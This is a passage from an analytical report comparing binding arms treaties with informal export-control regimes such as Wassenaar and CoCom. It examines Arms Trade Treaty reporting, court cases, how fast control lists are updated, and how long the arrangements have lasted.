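Many parties have not met even the duty to send in a yearly report. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gives the secretariat's figures.

| Year covered | Share submitted by the next conference | Share submitted by late August 2026 | Share of submitted reports not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2021 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
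| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The drop in compliance from 87% to 61% overstates the decline, because late reports for 2025 will keep arriving for years. Measured at the same stage in each cycle, reporting fell from 72% to 61%, with a low of 54% in between. Part of the fall also comes from states that joined later, many of which had no established licensing system. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, in its *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), calculates that 83% of the 61 states that owed a report for 2015 had also submitted one for 2024. Among all parties, 63% had filed every report they owed.

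The rise in confidential reports is harder to excuse. The treaty legally requires reporting, but of the 115 parties that owed a report for 2025, 70 had sent one by late August, and about 49 of those reports were public. Anyone trying to check the treaty's effect on the arms trade can therefore read official figures from fewer than half of these parties.

The secretariat also set up a restricted online platform where parties and signatories could exchange information, but they have never used it for that purpose. Governments that answered a survey mostly blamed a lack of awareness, though only 20 had replied when the secretariat presented the first results. Distrust may be another reason, since more than 100 governments could read anything posted there. The parties do discuss cases of diverted weapons in a closed forum, which held its seventh meeting in 2026.

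By 18 May 2026, 61 of the 138 states billed for that year's Arms Trade Treaty contributions had not paid in full, but together they owed only about $138,000, or 11% of the total, according to the ATT Secretariat's *ATT Provisional Budget Estimates for the Financial Year 2027* (2026). Solmirano (2025) reports in *Status of ATT Finances* that parties had eventually paid about 96% to 98% of earlier budgets. The August 2026 conference still warned that arrears put future meetings at risk. A bigger gap may open after December 2027, when Switzerland's current contribution of offices and services ends. That contribution is worth about $361,000 a year, more than a quarter of the secretariat's running costs.

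### The treaty in court

Campaigners have tried to use the treaty to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and Israel. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that British ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia unlawfully, because they had not tried to assess whether earlier Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The decision rested on Britain's own licensing criteria, which were based on EU rules that predated the treaty. Ministers redid the assessment and resumed licensing in July 2020, and a second challenge failed in 2023.

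Campaigners had less success in French courts. In July 2019 a Paris administrative court held that Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty regulated relations between states and created no rights that private groups could enforce. In 2023 France's highest administrative court ended the case on a different ground, holding that judges could not review arms export decisions because such decisions were part of the conduct of foreign relations.

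The greatest success came in the Netherlands. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague gave the government seven days to stop exports of F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The court relied on the treaty and the EU's binding rules on arms exports, and found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. The EU's "clear risk" test is easier to meet than the treaty's "overriding risk" test. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the lower court should have left the assessment to the minister. It gave the government six weeks to reconsider the licence and kept the exports suspended in the meantime.

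The High Court in London reached a different result on the same aircraft in June 2025. The Palestinian organisation Al-Haq had challenged the government's decision to exempt F-35 parts when it suspended about 30 other licences for Israel. The judges said they could not decide whether Britain was complying with the treaty, because Parliament had not made it part of domestic law.

Binding international law thus helped campaigners most where judges could already apply a similar rule from national or EU law. This reduces a treaty's advantage over a political commitment, since the regimes' control lists also become enforceable national law. But those lists restrain exporters, while the treaty limits what officials may license and so gives campaigners a reason to sue the government.

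### Has it changed the arms trade?

Good statistical evidence on this question is scarce, partly because of the treaty's membership. EU members already had binding export criteria in 2008, so joining should have changed their sales very little. The United States and Russia are not parties, and most countries that had weak controls before joining export few weapons. Parties and non-parties also differ in many other ways, so comparing them would make it hard to isolate the treaty's effect. The treaty's reports begin with 2015, so they do not cover earlier sales.

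The war in Yemen suggests that the treaty had little effect on its largest parties. Britain and France ratified it in 2014 and went on supplying Saudi Arabia after it began bombing Yemen in 2015. Germany stopped most of its sales to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The treaty had been in force for almost four years by then, so the scandal explains the timing better than the treaty does. This fits the political scientist Jennifer Erickson's argument in *Dangerous Trade* (2015), which is based on exports from before the treaty. She found that governments endorse humanitarian rules for arms sales largely for their international reputation, and that their practice lags behind unless a scandal threatens them at home.

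The treaty may have done more to improve licensing systems than to restrain sales. By August 2026, 94 parties had reported on the laws and procedures they use to apply it, and its trust fund had paid for 119 projects to help states carry it out. The ability to stop unlicensed shipments is a real gain for a country that had no controls, but the existence of a law is weak evidence that officials refuse dangerous sales. The treaty also falls short of some earlier commitments. For example, it requires parties to keep records for ten years, while a nonbinding 2005 UN agreement on tracing small arms calls for at least twenty.

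### How far the comparison goes

The ATT shows that supplier states do not avoid binding export rules on principle. Britain, Japan and Australia helped found Wassenaar, which is not a treaty, and then sponsored a treaty on some of the same weapons. The treaty had a different purpose. Its sponsors wanted to influence countries that had never controlled their arms trade and to give the public a standard for judging sales, so they needed rules that were open to every country. The regimes' founders wanted to keep particular technologies from particular buyers, which a few cooperative suppliers could begin to do without the buyers' consent.

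The Arms Trade Treaty also gives some support to Speier's prediction about letting buyers into the negotiations. India bargained as an importer and won protection for its supply contracts, while poorer countries secured a trust fund and a promise of help from parties able to provide it. None of them obtained weapons technology in return for joining. But the treaty denied them very little, so they had less need for compensation than buyers would have under a missile treaty.

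The comparison cannot show that a binding agreement to deny technology would have failed. The ATT differs from the regimes not only in legal form but also in its aims, its membership and the items it covers, so its low reporting rates and the absence of some exporters may have little to do with its being a treaty. A fairer test would have been for Wassenaar's members to make their existing promises binding among themselves, with the same lists and no new participants.

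## How fast control lists change under each form

A legally binding version of Wassenaar would have needed a way to keep its control lists up to date. Parties to several treaties can revise technical lists without ratification, and they do so about as quickly as the regimes do. Wassenaar's members have recently taken between a year and a half and two years to turn a proposal into law. Writers who praise the regimes' flexibility often mistakenly assume that a treaty's parties could not update its lists quickly because governments would have to ratify every change.

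### CoCom's periodic reviews

CoCom's members reviewed their lists in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The reviews were three or four years apart, so a new technology waited an average of 1.7 years for the next one to begin, unless governments agreed to deal with it sooner.

For the review that began in 1979, members had to submit proposals at least four months in advance. They then reviewed the list in two rounds, and the revised list took effect 60 days after they accepted it. Even an unopposed change therefore took about six months. The United States was sometimes slow to settle its position because much of its review machinery disappeared between reviews.

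CoCom could change its embargo list much faster when its member governments agreed politically. By Cupitt and McIntyre's estimates, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. After the war it shrank from 265 items to 170 between March and August 1954, and in 1958 it fell from 181 to 118 in four months. It later grew again and settled at around 150 by 1976. The counts are only a rough guide, since one entry might cover a single instrument and another a whole class of machines.

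In 1985 CoCom's members switched to continuous reviews on a four-year cycle. Two years later, the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* concluded that unanimity was essential for adding items but "an unnecessary obstacle" to removing them. A single objection could keep an outdated item on the list, and members that no longer believed in the control might then enforce it carelessly. The members had argued for ten years about which computers to deny the Soviet military before they compromised and lifted controls on the less powerful ones. They were a small group of allies facing a common adversary, so neither a large membership nor a hostile member can explain the delay.

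The National Academies recommended letting members remove items without unanimous agreement. They also suggested a "sunset" provision, under which some entries would lapse at the next review unless members agreed to keep them. Renewal would require every member's agreement, so one member could end a control by objecting but could not keep it in place alone.

### A year in today's regimes

According to *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014), all the current regimes take at least a year to change their lists. Wassenaar has the most developed procedure. Governments usually submit their proposals in early March, on a form that asks, among other things, whether countries outside the regime sell the item. Experts meet for two weeks in June, negotiate informally over the summer and meet again in the autumn. In December, the plenary approves whatever they have agreed. By an unwritten rule,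 a sponsor must withdraw and rewrite a proposal that has failed for three years.

In a typical year Wassenaar's members considered about 60 proposals, while the Australia Group and the MTCR each handled about a dozen at most. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made only occasional amendments to its trigger list from the 1970s until 2010. It then spent three years on a full review, with nine official sessions of about a week each, and approved 54 of roughly 120 proposals. Its members could have held such a review at any time, so a list without legal force can become as outdated as a treaty annex. The Zangger Committee's list has also changed slowly, with its sixth revision published in November 2025, 51 years after the original (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025).

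Slow updates to control lists do limited harm for nuclear equipment, which changes slowly, but more for computers. CoCom's 1954 list covered all electronic computers except office calculating machines. Its members later needed a threshold, and after several attempts they invented a measure of theoretical performance that no manufacturer otherwise used, which Wassenaar inherited. Evans reports that in the 1990s a change took about two years to get from proposal to national law, roughly the time in which computer performance doubled. A threshold that matched the best machines when a government proposed it would have been about half the performance of the best machines by the time it took effect, so delegates had to guess how far the technology would advance in the meantime.

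### Wassenaar since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow Wassenaar member, in February 2022. The outcomes of the plenaries since then are in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) and the corresponding statements for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | New controls named by the chair | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updated entries on high-performance computers, lasers, submunitions and satellite-navigation jammers |
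| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Updated entries on high-performance electronics; clarified those on sonar, optical sensors and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft as munitions; technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Clarified entries on directed-energy weapons and materials for making semiconductors |
| 2025 | None | Updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites; removed some obsolete items |
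| 2026 | Plenary scheduled for December | – |

Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes* counts 105 national proposals in 2022, far more than in the typical year Evans describes. That year the members also made some earlier controls permanent, including those on tools for intercepting communications, by deleting their "validity notes". These notes work much like the sunset provision the National Academies had recommended for CoCom.

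Wassenaar therefore kept working after the invasion, but it had trouble with the newest technologies. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister predicted that Russia might also block controls on advanced chip-making equipment. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* also attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. By 2024 American and European officials were discussing how to continue without Russia, in what WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition.

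Russia is only one reason for the slow progress. Brockmann points out that it is also hard to word an entry on an emerging technology so that the entry does not soon become obsolete. Vetoes had caused similar problems before Russia's. Evans noted in 2014 that several states had blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point.

The Australia Group is about as large as Wassenaar and also decides by consensus, but does not include Russia. It added four marine toxins in 2022, a chemical precursor in 2023 and peptide synthesizers in 2024. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes Russia, also made small additions in 2023 to cover new ways of producing heavy water, although its members could not agree on a public statement that year. Russia's membership seems to have mattered most where a proposal touched its rivalry with the West. The Australia Group may simply have had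 fewer such proposals.

### The wait for national law

Countries that use Wassenaar's list directly can apply a new decision immediately, but others can take a year or more to translate or reorganise the text and complete their own procedures.

The United States applied the Wassenaar Arrangement's December 2021 decisions in two stages. It placed controls on four technologies in August 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) followed in February 2023, 14 months after the plenary. The bureau's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) came more quickly, in October 2023.

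The European Union's annual update for the 2024 decisions entered into force on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' alert *EU updates dual-use control list*. By then Wassenaar's list was 11 months old, and the MTCR's annex, which the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* dates to 14 March 2024, was 20 months old. The European Commission announced its update for the 2025 decisions in September 2026, but it could not take effect before mid-November because of the two-month scrutiny period. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expected the same decisions to apply from 1 December 2026, almost a year after the Wassenaar plenary.

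The national stage therefore takes about as long as the negotiations, so a faster regime procedure would remove only part of the delay. A government acting alone can avoid both stages. The United States did this with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip rule designed to take effect on the day of publication.

### Treaties that change without ratification

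The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals for declaration and inspection in annexes called schedules. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian intelligence officer with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its schedules did not list these agents. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them to Schedule 1, which carries the strictest rules.

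Article XV of the convention provides a short route for technical changes:

1. The Executive Council, a body of 41 states, makes a recommendation to all the parties.
2. If it recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
3. If any party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
4. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the organisation's director-general notifies them, unless the parties choose another period.

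The Council recommended the three countries' proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia objected to this Western proposal and had proposed a list of its own, which the Council did not recommend. After the two sides negotiated, the Conference adopted the Western proposal and a revised Russian one on 27 November 2019, both by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took nearly 20 months, compared with about 12 if nobody had objected.

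Russia's objection delayed the change but could not block it. Russia had reason to take the threat of a vote seriously, because in June 2018 the parties had outvoted it 82 to 24 to let the convention's organisation identify the users of chemical weapons. In Wassenaar, a Russian objection blocks a change unless Russia withdraws it.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must submit proposals at least six months before a meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary sends out formal notice. In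 September 2007 the parties used this procedure to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants. The new limits took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the deadline for proposals.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure cannot add a new group of chemicals. To control hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, the parties had to amend the treaty. Some parties proposed an amendment in 2009, but the parties did not adopt one until October 2016, in Kigali. It entered into force in January 2019, and only for states that had ratified it. The adjustment procedure is therefore comparable to lowering a threshold on a control list, but not to adding an item.

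Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, in which a government's silence counts as consent. Under the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, an amendment needed explicit acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment adopted by a two-thirds majority takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. A government that objects is not bound by the change.

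After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for new rules on ship and port security. They ordered a review in November 2001, adopted the rules in December 2002 and brought them into force by July 2004.

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code is the closest shipping equivalent to a control list. It is a binding catalogue of thousands of substances and articles, with rules for packing and carrying each one. Governments revise it every two years by tacit acceptance. They adopted one edition in May 2024, allowed shippers to use it from January 2025 and made it compulsory in January 2026. Governments can therefore use a treaty to update a long technical list as well as to make an occasional urgent change.

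A flexible treaty list can also expand too much. The Declaration of London of 1909 divided goods into those that a navy could always seize on their way to an enemy, those it could sometimes seize and those it had to leave alone. Evans explains that a state could move items to a stricter list on its own, and that almost all trade became contraband during the First World War. The declaration never entered into force, but Britain and France at first applied it with their own changes.

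### Legal form, voting rule or numbers

The times in the following table run from the first proposal, or from the nearest date on record. The Wassenaar figures assume that governments submitted proposals in March of the year members agreed to them, though some may have been under discussion for longer.

| Change | Can one state block it? | Proposed | Agreed | In effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
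| CoCom review, 1979 rules | Yes | At least 4 months before the review | Varied | 60 days after agreement | At least 6 months, plus the wait for a review |
| Wassenaar changes of 2022, in the US | Yes | March 2022 | December 2022 | October 2023 | 19 months |
| Wassenaar changes of 2024, in the EU | Yes | March 2024 | December 2024 | November 2025 | 20 months |
| Wassenaar changes of 2025, in Britain | Yes | March 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 (due) | 21 months |
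| Peptide synthesizers, in the US | Yes | September 2022 (US notice) | 2024 | December 2024 | 27 months |
| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | No | October 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 20 months |
| Refrigerant limits, Montreal Protocol | No | March 2007 | September 2007 | May 2008 | 14 months |
| Ship security rules | No | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 31 months |
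| Kigali Amendment | No, but it binds only states that ratify | 2009 | October 2016 | January 2019 | Over 9 years |

The dates are not perfectly comparable, because those for the current regimes show when exporters in one place had to comply, while those for the treaties show when governments became legally bound. Some treaty parties would have needed more time to change their own laws, and Hogan Lovells lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the sources of the EU's annual update. Wassenaar reached agreement faster, in about nine months compared with 13 for the Novichok agents, but an agreement does not stop shipments until a government puts it into law.

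The shipping conventions of 1960 and 1974 offer the fairest comparison because they share a subject and a legal form. Tacit acceptance under the 1974 convention allowed amendments to take effect where the older procedure had blocked them. The two routes for changing the Montreal Protocol show the same difference within a single treaty. A treaty slows changes to a control list when each change needs ratification, as amendments to the Arms Trade Treaty do, but its founders can avoid this by including a simpler procedure for technical lists. Such procedures can be acceptable in Washington, since the US Senate has approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and the 1974 shipping convention.

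Wassenaar and the Chemical Weapons Convention are reasonable to compare, within limits, because Russia belongs to both and opposed Western proposals in both. Quantum computers are commercially valuable and Russia wants access to them, whereas Novichok agents have no commercial market, and after Salisbury Russia would have found it embarrassing to oppose any control on them. The Novichok decision was also the first change to the convention's schedules since it came into force in 1997, so it is not evidence that the procedure would cope with 60 disputed proposals a year.

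The Australia Group and the convention cover much the same chemicals, but comparing how fast they change their lists is not entirely fair, because the two speeds are not independent. Evans found that the group generally prefers to let the convention's parties act first, and goes ahead only if the matter is urgent and the parties cannot agree. Comparing the years it takes to negotiate a whole treaty with the months it takes a regime to revise an entry would be even less fair.

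The number of members matters mainly because of the consensus rule. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of no objection would be 84% with CoCom's 17 members, 66% with Wassenaar's 42, and 14% with the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a two-thirds rule, such objections would almost never defeat a proposal, whatever the size of the group. In reality, a few governments with strong interests do most of the objecting, so a regime's makeup matters more than its size. Brockmann reports complaints that the regimes' growth and greater diversity have made consensus harder to reach.

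The voting rule therefore explains more of the difference than legal form or the number of members does. The suppliers could have adopted majority voting without a treaty, and it would have constrained them less than in a binding agreement, because an outvoted member could have ignored the result without breaking international law. They still insisted on consensus, and they would probably have demanded it in a treaty too. The treaty's lists would then have changed no faster than the regimes' lists do.

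## How long political and treaty arrangements last

Five of the six supplier regimes still exist, and no member appears to have left any of them, although members can leave at any time without notice. By contrast, several governments have left binding arms treaties since 2001. The regimes' record is only partial evidence of durability, because a body can keep meeting after its members stop following its rules, and members can comply with rules they have already weakened. Durability therefore has four parts: the body survives, its members stay, they comply, and the rules are not weakened.

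### Lifespans and exits

| Regime | Years in operation | Members in 2000 | Latest membership | Long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 44 (1950–94) | – | 17 | None |
| Zangger Committee | 55 (since 1971) | – | 39 | None known |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 51 (since 1975) | 35 | 48 | 1978–91 |
| Australia Group | 41 (since 1985) | 30 | 42 and the EU | None |
| MTCR | 39 (since 1987) | 32 | 35 | None |
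| Wassenaar | 30 (since 1996) | 33 | 42 | None |

The figures for 2000 come from Beck (2000), in *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, and the current figures for the two nuclear bodies come from a Nuclear Suppliers Group presentation (2026). All 33 states that Beck listed as Wassenaar members still belonged in December 2025. But growth has slowed, and SIPRI (2023) describes an apparent stalemate over admitting new members to the MTCR.

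Russia and Ukraine stayed in the MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that in 2023 the members of these three regimes still had trouble agreeing on chairs and plenary statements.

Members have little reason to leave because membership constrains them so little. A government can block proposals it dislikes and can often interpret existing rules loosely. Membership also brings benefits. Beck quotes a Brazilian foreign ministry spokesperson who called joining the MTCR "a passport" to technologies that other countries had mastered. According to an analysis quoted in WorldECR (2024), Russia values Wassenaar for the status it confers and for the chance to veto proposals that might harm Russian interests. The lack of exits is therefore weak evidence that members are committed to the rules.

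### Treaty withdrawals and expiries

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The party must give notice, usually three to six months, but does not need the other parties' consent.

| Treaty | In force from | Notice | Withdrawal or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 6 months | US gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
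| INF Treaty | 1988 | 6 months | US gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 2002 | 6 months | US left on 22 November 2020, Russia on 18 December 2021 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | 150 days | Russia left on 7 November 2023 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1999 | 6 months, longer for a state at war | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026, Poland on 20 February 2026 |
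| New START | 2011 | 3 months | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| NPT | 1970 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 3 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 90 days | None |

The ABM and INF treaties each restrained only two rivals, so they ended when one withdrew. The mine treaty lost five parties that border Russia but still has about 160. Open Skies also survives, but its remaining parties can no longer fly over Russia or the United States, the two countries that mattered most to it. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the numerical limits, so for its last three years the treaty worked much like a political commitment.

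The NPT's three-month notice period for withdrawal made a difference at least once. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, and the United States used the three months to negotiate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it argued that it had to give only one more day's notice.

### Members that stay and break the rules

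In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, which did not accept full-scope safeguards. Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, write that 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group considered the shipments inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but could only urge Moscow to stop. Members of other regimes also neglected routine reporting. Beck and Gahlaut cite a congressional audit which found that the United States had reported none of its 27 licence refusals under the Australia Group between 1996 and 2001. Almost half of Wassenaar's members had missed deadlines for reporting refusals.

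Parties to treaties have broken more important rules. The Soviet Union ran a very large germ weapons programme after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. It could respond by suspending its own obligations, a legal remedy the nuclear suppliers lacked in 2001, and it did so in February 2019, on the same day it gave notice of withdrawal. The suspension helped end the treaty but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

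These cases cannot show whether political commitments or treaties produce better compliance, because nobody has a full count of the sales that regime members refused or the weapons that treaty parties chose not to build.

### What studies of survival have found

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examined 561 formal organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a statistical model to estimate how particular features affect an organisation's risk of dying over time. Security organisations died more often than average, and global organisations less often than regional ones. If informal bodies followed the same pattern, the supplier regimes' focus on security would put them at greater risk.

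Vabulas and Snidal found that only 19 of the 149 informal organisations they studied (13%) had ended without a replacement by 2017, while 36 had acquired a treaty, a permanent secretariat or both. They compare the 13% with a rate of 34% for formal organisations in an older dataset, but warn that informal bodies are generally younger and have had less time to end.

The comparison also defines death inconsistently. The formal organisations counted as dead include those that governments replaced or merged, while the 13% covers only informal bodies that died without a replacement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 61 successions and 40 mergers or absorptions. Without them, 117 of her 561 organisations died, or about 21%. That is still more than 13%, but the difference in age between the two groups could easily explain the gap.

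Errors in the data add to the uncertainty. *Analyzing International Organizations* (Roger and Rowan, 2020) found that the standard dataset of formal organisations wrongly includes as many as 30 informal ones, such as the GATT. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their sources favour established bodies, so they have probably missed some informal groups that met a few times and disappeared.

Their figures still allow a rough check on the invented example in the section on theory, which gave the informal deal a 10% chance of ending each year. The 94 organisations that remained purely informal had an average age of 19, so their combined age was about 1,800 years. If 19 others ended over at least that many years of operation, the chance of ending was about 1% a year or less. At 1%, the informal deal in the example stays ahead of the treaty for 50 years instead of 12. But the example made the seemingly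 doubtful assumptions that the treaty never ended and that the informal deal yielded the same benefit every year it survived.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested which features help formal organisations survive, using a random sample of 150 organisations stratified by type. Organisations with larger secretariats were significantly less likely to die. No other feature significantly predicted death, including clauses that made a treaty easier to amend or leave. Debre and Dijkstra accept that powerful governments may give large staffs to the organisations they most want to keep, in which case staff size would not be the cause of survival. Organisations with weak institutions and divided members were more likely to be replaced, and CoCom fitted that description in the early 1990s.

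The regimes have lasted either because member governments still find them useful or because nobody thinks closing them is worth the trouble. Officials protecting their jobs are unlikely to explain it, since the regimes have very small staffs or none.

A member's exit might matter less than one would expect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally end an organisation, although it can end sooner when founding members leave. Russia helped to found both Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its departure would be the riskier kind. But their finding comes from treaty-based organisations and may not apply to these two regimes, and a Russian exit would also remove a member that often blocks decisions.

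### The selection problem

Governments do not choose between treaties and political commitments at random, so one form may last longer than the other because of the kinds of bargain it is used for. The United States and the Soviet Union may have wanted treaties on missiles because they distrusted each other, while allies coordinating their export controls had less need for treaties. If so, treaties would fail more often because they covered harder bargains.

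Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose that legal form makes no difference at all. Hard bargains have a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and easy ones a 1% chance. If 80% of treaties but only 20% of political commitments cover hard bargains, the annual rates of collapse are:

- Treaties: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%
- Political commitments: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

Treaties would look more than twice as fragile, even though the legal form had no effect. The bias would reverse if governments made treaties mainly where they already agreed, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected. The two rates would then swap, and treaties would look more durable than they are.

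SALT II offers a better comparison because the parties and the subject stay the same. It would have expired at the end of 1985 if the United States had ratified it. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer observe its limits, and American forces exceeded them that November. SALT II therefore lasted slightly longer as a political commitment than it would have as a treaty. The six months between the announcement and the first American breach also matched the notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal. This is a single case, and both governments had military reasons to keep the limits for a while, but it shows that political commitments between rivals do not always collapse quickly.

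### Regimes that nobody closes

No supplier regime has an expiry date, so members never have to decide whether to renew it. A regime could therefore survive long after its members had stopped being able to agree on anything important, and its existence would give them an excuse not to build a better one. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle any of the regimes in 2025, even though states were increasingly acting alone or through other groups. SIPRI took this as a sign that many states still valued the regimes, but inertia could also explain it.

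Lacking an expiry date is a weakness of most treaties too. Only four of the 218 formal organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study ended because their founding treaty expired. But a treaty with an expiry date can lapse while it is still useful if relations are too poor to negotiate another, as New START shows. As a middle course, the NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

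An inactive body can also become useful again. United Nations University's *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) warns against closing institutions too early when they may have latent value. Vabulas and Snidal count an informal organisation as dead after ten years without activity. A researcher who applied that rule in 1990 would have recorded that the Nuclear Suppliers Group died in 1978, but its members met again in 1991 and soon adopted stricter rules.

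The regimes' control lists can stay in force after a regime ends because member states have written them into national law. If Wassenaar stopped meeting, exporters in member countries would still need licences for the same items until their governments changed the law, just as most of CoCom's controls remained in place after it dissolved.

This keeps the lists in place but not the policy behind them, since officials remain free to grant every licence. National lists would also diverge without a common text to copy, and even with one, governments update their lists at different times. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group may apply a change when the group announces it each year or wait for the IAEA to publish it, which happens only every three years. The IAEA published the group's decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in April 2026.

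### Where legal form made a difference

Relying on political commitments instead of treaties did the most damage to the content of the rules, because a government can reinterpret a political commitment without facing a legislature that approved the original meaning. The United States, for example, loosened its reading of the MTCR's rule on drones without needing its partners' agreement or a vote in Congress.

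Reagan had much more trouble reinterpreting the ABM Treaty. In October 1985 his administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that earlier administrations had considered forbidden. Senators replied that this was not the treaty they had approved. Congress withheld money for tests that only the new reading would permit, and in 1988 the Senate attached a condition to the INF Treaty saying that a president could not depart from the meaning the two branches had shared at ratification. The Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. Legal form thus helped preserve the rule, although President George W. Bush was still able to withdraw from the treaty in 2002. Missile defence also mattered more to senators than drone exports did, so the contrast is not due to form alone.

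In a single decision in September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its central rules, the requirement for full-scope safeguards, even though India's 1974 test had prompted the group's creation. The United States wanted to sell India reactors, and it pressed reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand until they agreed. If the requirement had been in a treaty without an exemption clause, the members would probably have had to amend the treaty, and some parliaments would have had to approve the amendment. That would have given opponents more time and more allies, though perhaps not enough to block the exemption.

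The group's status as a political arrangement also partly explains the long gap between its meetings, but even if members had been required to meet, France could still have rejected full-scope safeguards every time.

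## Whether outsiders accept rules they did not write

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 45 members when it exempted India in 2008. More than a hundred other governments had accepted full-scope safeguards as parties to the NPT, and none of them had a vote on whether India could buy nuclear supplies without doing the same. Recipient states are usually in this position. They can lobby the members of a regime, but they cannot attend its meetings, see the intelligence behind a refusal or appeal the decision.

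Whether this makes the regimes illegitimate depends on how legitimacy is defined. By one definition, a rule is legitimate if the governments it affects accept it, whoever wrote it. By another, it is legitimate only if those governments had a fair chance to shape it and can challenge how others apply it. The supplier regimes plainly fail the second test. Whether they pass the first is harder to judge, because many governments that denounce the rules at the United Nations also adopt them domestically.

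### What the treaties promised buyers

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit about trade. It bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves, "including those in any international agreements", that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals.

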